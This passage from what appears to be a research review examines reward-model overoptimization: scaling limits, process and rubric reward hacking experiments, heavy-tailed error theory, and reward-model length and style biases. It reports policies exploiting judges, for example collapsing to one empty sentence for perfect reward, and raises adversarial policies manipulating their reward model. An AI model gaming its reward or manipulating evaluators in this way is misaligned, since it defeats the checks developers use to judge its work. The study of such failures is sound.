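The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which a share p suits the prompt on average. The comparisons carry no information about other responses, so choosing one that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about 2pM normally distributed scores. A similar minimization over t shows that this yields at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the gain cannot exceed the smaller one.

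Suppose one response in a thousand suits a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit corresponds to log 601, or 6.4 nats. Best-of-n reaches this limit at about n = 1,600. Past that point, only more comparisons raise the ceiling, not more samples.

Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large budgets, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. They use the comparisons on every pair from a group of about √(2M) responses, which yields a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of at most e^K suitable responses from this group and returns the highest-ranked one. The result keeps the same form when labels are noisy, because each response is compared with all the others and chance errors average out.

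This theory predicts that gold reward will level off rather than fall. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected gold score given the comparisons. With this proxy, any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward, so raising one can't lower the other. A shortage of data therefore only stops the gains. For gold reward to fall, the proxy must overrate the outputs it favors, as trained networks evidently can.

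The experiments don't establish how large that fall is. Aouad and colleagues plot gold and proxy reward for n up to 8,192, or 8 nats, for proxies trained on four amounts of data. But they fit their law only to the peaks and give no figure for any loss beyond them. They also don't fit the KL at which the peak occurs, so their rule for the KL budget rests more on theory than on measurement. They used gold scores to find each peak, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

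Aouad and colleagues collected 300 comparisons per prompt, so a larger M meant more prompts. The smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered two prompts, and the largest covered 1,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, so the gain from more data may come from more varied prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts could help less. The law still fit even though the theory assumes normally distributed gold scores and the scores were skewed on the four prompts they examined. They leave human preferences for future work.

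### Rewards for individual reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, either as well as or instead of the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring the reasoning makes such a model harder to fool. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward and the answer key as an independent check.

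Tiwari and colleagues ran the training with two reward models. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, mean reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy had collapsed to a single introductory sentence that attempts no mathematics. Because the Qwen model was trained to locate the first wrong step, they used its lowest step score as the reward for a whole solution. This method doesn't penalize a solution that makes no claims, since it contains no wrong step.

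In these runs, true reward doesn't rise and then fall as it did in the 2022 results. A 1.5B model solves very few AIME problems to begin with, so accuracy had little room to fall. In the Skywork run, proxy reward rose a lot while true reward rose almost not at all. The Qwen run shows a loss, though it is small in percentage points.

The reward models' behavior before training is more informative. Tiwari and colleagues had language models rephrase ordinary solutions while preserving the mathematics, and the scores hardly changed, with an average change of −0.02 for a 7B Skywork model. After reinforcement learning against the 1.5B Skywork model, the policy's solutions to AIME problems from 2025 received an average score of 0.641, up from 0.246 for the starting policy. Rephrasing cut this to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording, which had barely affected the scores of ordinary solutions.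 The comparison is imperfect because the before and after tests used Skywork models of different sizes.

Tiwari and colleagues also ran a tougher test, searching for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. These strings raised the small Skywork model's reward from 0.24 to 0.95, but the Qwen model's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.44. A policy trained against the Qwen model with reinforcement learning still earned a perfect score by writing almost nothing.

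### Rubrics and the choice of judge

For tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended medical questions, some developers write a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model judges which criteria an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science prompts.

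They compared two judges as sources of reward. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel was made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and Mahmoud and colleagues used it only for evaluation. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The results for medicine depend heavily on the check:

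| Check | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the training judge | Rose until the end or nearly so | Rose until the end or nearly so |
| Panel using the same rubrics | Rose much less, then levelled off | Rose along with the training reward |
| HealthBench | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 | Still rising at the last checkpoint, at 0.316 |
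| Overall quality on a 7-point scale, judged without a rubric | Fell by 2.26 points | Fell by 0.95 points |

With the weak judge, HealthBench shows the familiar rise and fall. The panel's verdicts on individual criteria indicate that the policy was increasingly exploiting the judge. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. In medicine this share rose from 39% to 65%. For policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, it started near the same level and rose by about 25 points, so the larger policies were no less prone to exploit the judge. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

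Training with the strong judge removed the decline on HealthBench but not the decline found by judges without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the policy trained with the strong judge against the starting policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it did not. On the 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

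A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Longer answers could include more of the rewarded items with little risk of a penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation because they did not retrain with reweighted rubrics.

The judges without a rubric may be biased against long answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps, argues against explaining such results by judge bias, because a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down and so can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises. That is correct for a constant bias, but a judge that unfairly penalizes length would give lower scores as answers grew longer, even if they were otherwise just as good. In the experiment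 by Mahmoud and colleagues, the number of incorrect claims also rose during training, so bias against length is probably not the whole explanation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split in clinical consultation. Training on a rubric raised coverage by five points, while appropriateness, measured on criteria kept out of training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level. Two judges worked without a rubric, and both preferred the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in nearly all. These figures are averages over three training runs, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration.

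The same paper gives direct evidence for the main reservation about the 2022 design, that a check closely related to the proxy understates the damage. Gao and colleagues suspected this of their own gold model. A judge from the same model family as the training judge also found a loss, but a smaller one. It accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half after.

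Both rubric experiments still use language models as the check. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human graders on individual criteria and found agreement within the range that human graders reach with one another. This supports the panel's grading with rubrics, but it is weaker support for the same models' overall judgments without a rubric, which produced the most worrying result.

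Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. It tracked the panel's reward in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In the weak-judge runs, it indicated when to stop training, which the training reward never did. However, the gap can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge runs, it kept shrinking until the last checkpoint, even as judges without a rubric preferred the starting policy.

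### Results without a decline

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy scores every output wrongly but ranks them correctly, so selecting for it never hurts on average. The paper also summarizes Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of sampling methods, in which true reward can rise and then fall (the hump), rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

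True quality may also stay the same while the proxy score rises. Wahi describes a production system that optimized the text of a prompt instead of a model's parameters. One revision adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) includes a case of steady improvement, from an experiment in which a model trained over five rounds on solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Different versions used different filters to decide which solutions to keep. The experiment measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of problems the model did not train on.

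| Filter on training solutions | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 46.8% | 46.0% | 44.2% | 42.8% | 41.4% |
| Correct final answer | 45.5% | 46.4% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 48.6% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| Correct answer and checks on the reasoning | 45.5% | 47.2% | 48.6% | 49.8% | 50.6% | 51.2% |

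Accuracy kept rising only when the filter also checked the arithmetic, the logic and the problem's constraints. In the first round, these checks rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers. Accuracy fell by one percentage point, or five problems out of 500, under both the answer-only and majority-vote filters, so the falls could be partly chance. The set-up also exerts less optimization pressure than best-of-n with a large n, because a filter accepts every solution that passes rather than selecting only the highest-scoring one. Five rounds may be too few to expose any errors in the reasoning checks.

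The other results without a decline have different explanations. Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench scores kept rising because the training judge made fewer mistakes that the policy could exploit. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the 6.9B model trained with IPO stayed closer to its starting policy for the same λ, so it may never have reached the KL at which the other runs declined.

Many evaluations of reward models don't apply enough optimization pressure to find a decline. *HSRM* (2026) tests verifiers by using them to choose among eight solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a pressure of only 1.2 nats. Training the verifier on 500 problems instead of 25 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 83.4% to 86.2%, and training it on 125 instead of 10 raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.5% to 77.8%. More data therefore made the verifiers better at ranking a handful of ordinary solutions.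 The results don't show whether the verifiers would hold up against several hundred, since the 2021 verifier was also still improving at eight samples.

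## Why stronger optimization finds the errors

In the experiments so far, heavier optimization sometimes lowered true reward and sometimes only stopped improving it. Simple mathematical models account for both outcomes. Each assumes a particular kind of error in the proxy and shows how true reward changes as selection for proxy reward gets stronger. The damage depends on how large the error can get and on whether it favors bad outputs.

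### Independent noise

Suppose the proxy reward P is the true reward X plus an error Z that is unrelated to X. The error can be the same every time the reward model scores a given answer. For example, a model might always overrate one answer by half a point and underrate another by the same amount. It has this kind of error as long as its mistakes are unrelated to quality. So the 2022 experiment can contain noise in this sense even though its labels had no randomness.

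Let X and Z be normally distributed with mean zero, and let

k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Now consider X − kP, the part of the true reward that kP leaves unexplained. Its covariance with P is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so knowing P reveals nothing about this remainder, and the remainder averages zero. Hence

average of X, given P = p, is kp.

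Only the fraction k of an apparent gain is real. With equal variances, k is one half, so an output that scores 4 has an average true reward of 2, and the other two points are luck. If X and Z each have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-n gives these averages (by arithmetic):

| n | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

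*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates the item's value. The loss is smaller than the halved score suggests. A perfect proxy would reach a true reward of 3.24 at n = 1,000, and the noisy one still reaches 71% of that. In general, the noisy proxy achieves a fraction √k of the true reward that a perfect proxy would.

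True reward rises with each row of the table because k is positive however noisy the proxy is. As long as the noise is normal, this holds even if true reward isn't. Raising the proxy score from p to p′ then multiplies the relative probability of each possible true reward x by a factor proportional to e^((p′−p)x/Var(Z)). This factor grows with x, so a higher score always shifts the odds toward better outputs. Normal noise makes the proxy overestimate true reward, but it can't make true reward fall as the proxy score rises.

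Gao and colleagues prove the formula for normal true reward with noise that is either normal or confined to a very narrow range. They infer from the fall in gold reward that the noise in their experiment violates these assumptions or that some other mechanism is at work. Real reward models are most likely to violate the assumption that noise is independent of true reward. If a model overrates long answers, for example, its error depends on length, which is usually related to quality.

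### Errors with heavy tails

Independent errors can do more damage if very large ones are too common. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Financial returns have heavy tails. The normal distribution has a light tail, because its tail probability falls faster than any exponential.

Suppose the error follows a power law, with the density of an error of size z falling as z^(−4), and true reward x is normal with variance 1. Reaching a proxy score p takes an error of p − x. When p is large, the density of that error hardly changes over the plausible values of x, so the score gives almost no information about true reward. Expanding (p − x)^(−4) gives an average true reward of about 4/p, or 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. If the error were also normal with variance 1, the averages would be 5 and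 50.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. Goodhart's law takes only a very weak form when the discrepancy is normally distributed. A power-law discrepancy with a thicker tail than the goal produces a strong form, in which the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that staying close to the starting policy doesn't prevent the damage if the proxy reward has a heavy tail. For any target average proxy reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

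The policy constructed in the proof raises the probability of outputs scoring above a threshold t to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. These outputs score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p_t), where p_t is the starting probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p_t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

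For example, suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, and the policy raises that probability to 10/t. The following figures are calculated from these invented values.

| Threshold t | Starting probability of exceeding it | New probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
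| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15.0 | 0.0024 |

If a reward model's error is normally distributed, a policy within 0.0024 nats of the starting one can change its average error by at most 0.07 standard deviations. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy that close can raise its average score by 15, a gain that would require 150 nats if the error were normal with the same variance. Almost all of the policy's outputs are the same as before, but one in 10,000 earns an extremely high score, and the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

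This part of the theory assumes only that the proxy is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed. The error doesn't have to be independent of true reward. Gans's formula for the optimal policy also fails when the proxy is heavy-tailed. It weights each output by e^(r/λ), and the average of those weights is then infinite for every penalty strength λ, so the penalized problem has no best policy.

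The theorem shows that such policies exist, but a training run may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL would both keep growing during training, which could let true reward grow too. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold KL at a fixed value. There, a policy can raise its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and offset the added KL by exploiting less often or by lowering the quality of its other answers. Once proxy reward is already large, lowering quality is the more effective of the two.

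They also analyze a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold without limit. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and the tail of true reward is sufficiently lighter, the average true reward of the remaining outputs returns to its starting level. The proof uses a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. Independent errors can thus make true reward rise and then fall, but only back to its starting level, so they don't explain policies that end up worse than the starting one, as in the five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tested.

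### What light tails guarantee

The same procedure has the opposite result when the error is independent and light-tailed. Suppose the error's tail thins faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and true reward has no upper limit. Each additional point of error is then less likely relative to the last, until an extra point of true reward becomes the likelier way to reach the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that average true reward then grows without limit, and conclude that light-tailed independent error prevents overoptimization.

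That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which describes only the limit. Suppose the proxy equals true reward, except that one output in 1,000 receives a bonus of 10 points regardless of quality. The bonus is bounded and independent, so its tail is as light as possible. If true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-n gives (by arithmetic):

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
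| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.24 |

Up to about 100 draws, the bonus rarely turns up and best-of-n selects for quality. By 3,000 draws, about three outputs have the bonus, and best-of-n almost always picks one of them, which leaves little room to select for quality. Quality recovers only when there are enough draws for best-of-n to choose among many outputs with the bonus. The theorem correctly predicts this recovery, but a developer who can draw only 3,000 samples would see quality fall without seeing it recover.

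### The tails of two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues had two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha, each score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama responses. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but the policies people optimize don't start out writing random tokens.

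Sampling rarely reaches the far tail of the reward distribution, so the researchers also searched for very high-scoring sequences with an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence scored only about two points above Llama's average and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. Best-of-n sampling raises the average reward far more at the same KL divergence.

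This is good but limited evidence against the catastrophic case in these two models. The test used 16,000 samples, so it covers optimization only up to roughly best-of-16,000, or 8.7 nats, and reinforcement learning often goes further. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also inferred the error's tail from the measured distribution of the whole reward. A light-tailed reward could contain a heavy-tailed error only if the true reward's tail cancelled the error's tail, which they consider unusual.

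Light tails don't explain the 2022 results, in which gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues think that the error and true reward were not independent, and that outputs with large errors were also bad. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

They warn that the independence assumption can't simply be weakened to a requirement that the error average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, true reward is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get no error. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that middle band, because large errors are far more common than large true rewards. They say average true reward approaches 0 as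 the proxy score rises, but the limit should be 1, because outputs near the top of the band need the smallest error to reach a given score. The counterexample still works, since average true reward stays bounded, whereas under independence it would grow without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes definitions of the effect's strength that don't assume a reward model's errors are independent of the output's true quality. This is more realistic, because the errors come from features of the output that usually also affect its quality.

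### Features that the proxy leaves out

Some proxies leave out part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase at once. The optimizer receives a proxy that increases with some attributes and ignores the rest.

Their first theorem shows that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. The proxy gives no reward for maintaining these attributes. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and gain proxy reward, so the state wouldn't be final.

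They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. These starting values are invented, but the other numbers follow from them by arithmetic if the optimizer raises both rewarded attributes equally.

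| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early optimization helps because revenue and engagement start out neglected. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, which in this example is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, a unit of resource spent on revenue adds seven times as much utility as a unit spent on diversity. The gains are equal when all four attributes equal 5, and beyond that point each transfer of resources loses more utility than it gains. The proxy has the same omission throughout, but the omission does no harm while the rewarded attributes are the ones most worth improving.

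Their second theorem gives two conditions under which fully optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy drives utility below any chosen standard, regardless of the optimization algorithm. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than any given standard (mathematically, the set of feasible states that meet the standard is compact). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that if the compactness condition fails, an optimizer can push some incomplete proxy to its maximum while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

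Language models fit these assumptions only partly. A reward model scores the whole output and may give every important feature some weight, whereas the theorem requires a proxy that ignores a feature entirely. Features also don't always compete, since a clear answer can also be correct. Competition is easier to see in the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, where completeness improved while other qualities got worse. But the quality of an answer has a lower limit in any experiment, so the theorem's unlimited loss does not apply directly.

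The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the idea of omission. It proposes that every reward model compresses a rich set of human concerns into one number, and so gives the same score to outputs that people would judge very differently. A flawed reward model may, for example, give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Compression alone wouldn't push the policy toward either one. But the survey adds that reaching a high score through the blind spot often takes fewer resources than doing the task, which creates the same competition for resources as in the recommendation example. This hypothesis organizes many known cases, but it doesn't predict how much true reward will be lost with a given reward model.

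### Unfamiliar outputs and the four Goodhart effects

A reward model can also track every important feature well on the outputs it has seen but score unfamiliar ones wrongly. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the model learns to score longer answers higher, which works until answers grow longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues give this example and report seeing the problem in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when people would prefer short ones.

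This is one of four mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the taxonomy.

| Effect | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, so selection also picks up the difference | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values | Rewarding length beyond the range where longer answers were better |
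| Causal | The proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Padding answers because informative answers tend to be long |
| Adversarial | An agent deliberately games the proxy | A policy that manipulates its own reward model |

Independent noise is the simplest regressional case. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the basketball example, says this effect seems the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" The Bayesian correction scales each score down by the fraction k. If all scores are equally noisy, this corrects the expected reward but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n selects the same output. The correction can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, and a developer has to know which ones.

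*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behavior as a system scales up. They don't appear in typical outputs, so examining those outputs gives little warning of them.

Causal effects depend on how the optimizer works. Best-of-n chooses among answers written by the starting policy. The longer ones tend to be more informative, so choosing them may still help. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to write longer answers that contain no more information. Gao and colleagues treat the causal effect as a generalization of the regressional one and expect the two to produce similar curves.

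In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton relate the Goodhart taxonomy to the coefficients of their scaling laws. Proxy reward and the α term of gold reward both grow roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. They attribute the difference between the two slopes to the regressional effect. If true reward and noise were both normal with equal variance, the gold slope would be half the proxy slope. They attribute the β term, and with it most of the fall in gold reward, to reward models failing outside their training distribution. Under reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α. On this reading, size mainly improved the models' judgment of unfamiliar outputs.

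This reading is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Gao and colleagues inferred the mechanism from the shape of the curves and did not sort the proxies' errors by type. The fall in gold reward rules out independent, normally distributed noise as the only error, but an omitted feature, a heavy tail or a rare bonus could each cause such a fall. The slopes are also approximate, because a straight line fitted the proxy reward poorly.

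Gao et al. did not expect adversarial effects in their experiment because they considered the models too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They warn that the scaling laws may break down once models are capable of them. In the other three mechanisms, the proxy's errors already exist and optimization reaches them without seeking them. An adversarial policy would look for errors or create them, so measurements on non-adversarial policies are a poor guide to how it would behave.

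### Why ordinary testing misses the errors

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training, and the test error is the share it gets wrong. After optimization, the important measure is regret, the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the optimized one. A reward model with a tiny test error can still lead to large regret, because the test weights outputs by how often they occur before optimization, and optimization changes how often they occur.

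Suppose a share ε of the starting policy's outputs contains a flaw that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n can select an output only if it appears among the n draws, so it can't multiply any output's probability by more than n. When nε is small, flawed outputs stay rare whatever their scores, and a low error does guarantee low regret from the flaw, as long as no single output is disastrous. If the flawed outputs have the highest scores, best-of-n selects one whenever one appears, as with answer C in Gans's example. If one output in 1,000 is flawed, the chance of selecting a flawed output is 1% at n = 10, about 10% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

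Reinforcement learning has no such cap on the multiplier. If a fraction ε of the starting policy's outputs are flawed, a policy that produces only those outputs, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/ε) nats from the starting policy. That is 6.9 nats if the flaw occurs once in 1,000 outputs and 13.8 nats if it occurs once in a million, so making the flaw a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats. The test error would have to be well below one in 22,000 to guarantee anything about a policy 10 nats from the start.

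Labelers and researchers in the summarization project disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons, so no test against human choices can measure an error that affects only one in several hundred. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise argue that ordinary tests can't detect the nonlinear effects that cause the strong form of Goodhart's law after deployment.

Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy with this weakness. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and scored them with a reward model. The proxy equalled the true reward except among its top few percent of scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Under best-of-n, true reward rose and then fell as n increased. When the disagreement was confined to the top 5%, a gentler selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

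A comparison test would barely have detected the problem. If the proxy reverses the order only within the top 5% of responses, it gets a random pair wrong only when both responses are in that group. That happens in 0.25% of pairs, so the proxy would be 99.75% accurate. Yet best-of-n with 50 draws has a 92% chance of selecting a response from that group.

### When best-of-n must lose true reward

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks outputs, so it is easy to analyze. Let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs at rank u, where u runs from 0 to 1 as in the derivation of the KL formula. If every output has its own rank, as Khalaf and colleagues assume, the expected true reward of best-of-n is the average of r(u) weighted by the density n·u^(n−1). This density concentrates near the top rank as n grows.

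As n grows, average true reward must therefore approach that of the very highest-ranked outputs. Best-of-n must eventually lose true reward if some smaller n achieved a higher average than these outputs have, but it can't lose in the long run if they are also the best outputs. Whether a real reward model meets either condition depends on outputs that ordinary samples almost never contain, since drawing 1,000 outputs reveals very little about the top one in a million.

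The turning points follow from the derivative. Khalaf and colleagues show that the peak satisfies

∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

with u running from 0 to 1. The average of log u among selected outputs is −1/n, so the equation requires true reward to have zero covariance with log u among them, much like the condition for the peak in Gans's example.

They also prove, in a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", that as n increases, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. This allows four patterns, including steady improvement, so the theorem doesn't show that a fall is inevitable, although in the abstract they call the rise and fall an inevitable property of these methods.

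The theorem is also too general. It covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, but in the example with the 10-point bonus, true reward turns twice, starting to fall after about 100 draws and to recover after about 3,000. The example meets the theorem's conditions if true reward is cut off at five standard deviations and shifted to be non-negative, and both turns remain. The conclusion does hold if r(u) turns at most once, so that the proxy's ranking goes from good to bad, or from bad to good, only once between the bottom rank and the top.

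The averaged curves in the 2022 experiment are consistent with gold reward rising and then falling only once, at least up to 60,000 samples. In the riddle about what is full of holes, however, gold reward rose, fell and then recovered. These are single answers rather than expected values, so the evidence is inconclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that gold reward will stay down once it has fallen for a given prompt.

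## What the exposed errors look like

The theory explains how selection exposes a reward model's errors, but it doesn't predict which features the model will overrate. Researchers repeatedly find that reward models overrate length, a confident or familiar style, and agreement with the user. These features tend to accompany quality in the answers people ordinarily compare, which helps explain why reward models learn them.

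In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured these biases in five open reward models. Four are recent and perform close to the best available, and the fifth is an older model built on the language model DeBERTa. The researchers did not train a policy against any of them. Except for best-of-n tests of the length bias, their results show errors that an optimizer could exploit, not what happened when one was applied.

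### Length

Longer answers often contain more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) concludes from a review of the evidence that this explains part of the correlation between length and reward. The correlation becomes a problem when a policy adds words without adding information.

To separate the effect of length from that of correctness, Fein and colleagues used grade-school problems from GSM8K. For each problem, a Llama model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer (171 words) and a padded version of the right answer (477 words). Padding the right answer changed how often each of the five reward models scored it above the wrong one. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at ordinary lengths, but it usually scored the padded right answer above the wrong one.

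Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Optimizing against one of these models would push a policy toward shorter answers, so knowing that reward models have a length bias isn't enough to predict whether outputs will get longer or shorter.

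Length bias did little damage at moderate optimization pressure. Fein and colleagues selected the best of 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, a pressure of 3.2 nats, with and without a correction that removes length information from the reward model's internal representation. Average accuracy over the five models was 62.1% without the correction and 62.8% with it. But best-of-64, unlike reinforcement learning, can only choose among lengths that the starting policy already produces.

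### Style and confidence

Wang and colleagues list formatting and an authoritative tone among the surface features that reliably won approval during training. Fein and colleagues measured a broader feature, how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing. They computed how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models. An answer counted as closer to one model's style if it was more probable under that model than under the others.

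Resemblance correlated only weakly with reward, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. For individual language models the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variance in how a reward model ranks answers. Some of this correlation may reflect answer quality. If one language model writes better answers than the rest, a reward model that scores its style higher will often rank answers correctly, until a policy learns to copy the style without the quality.

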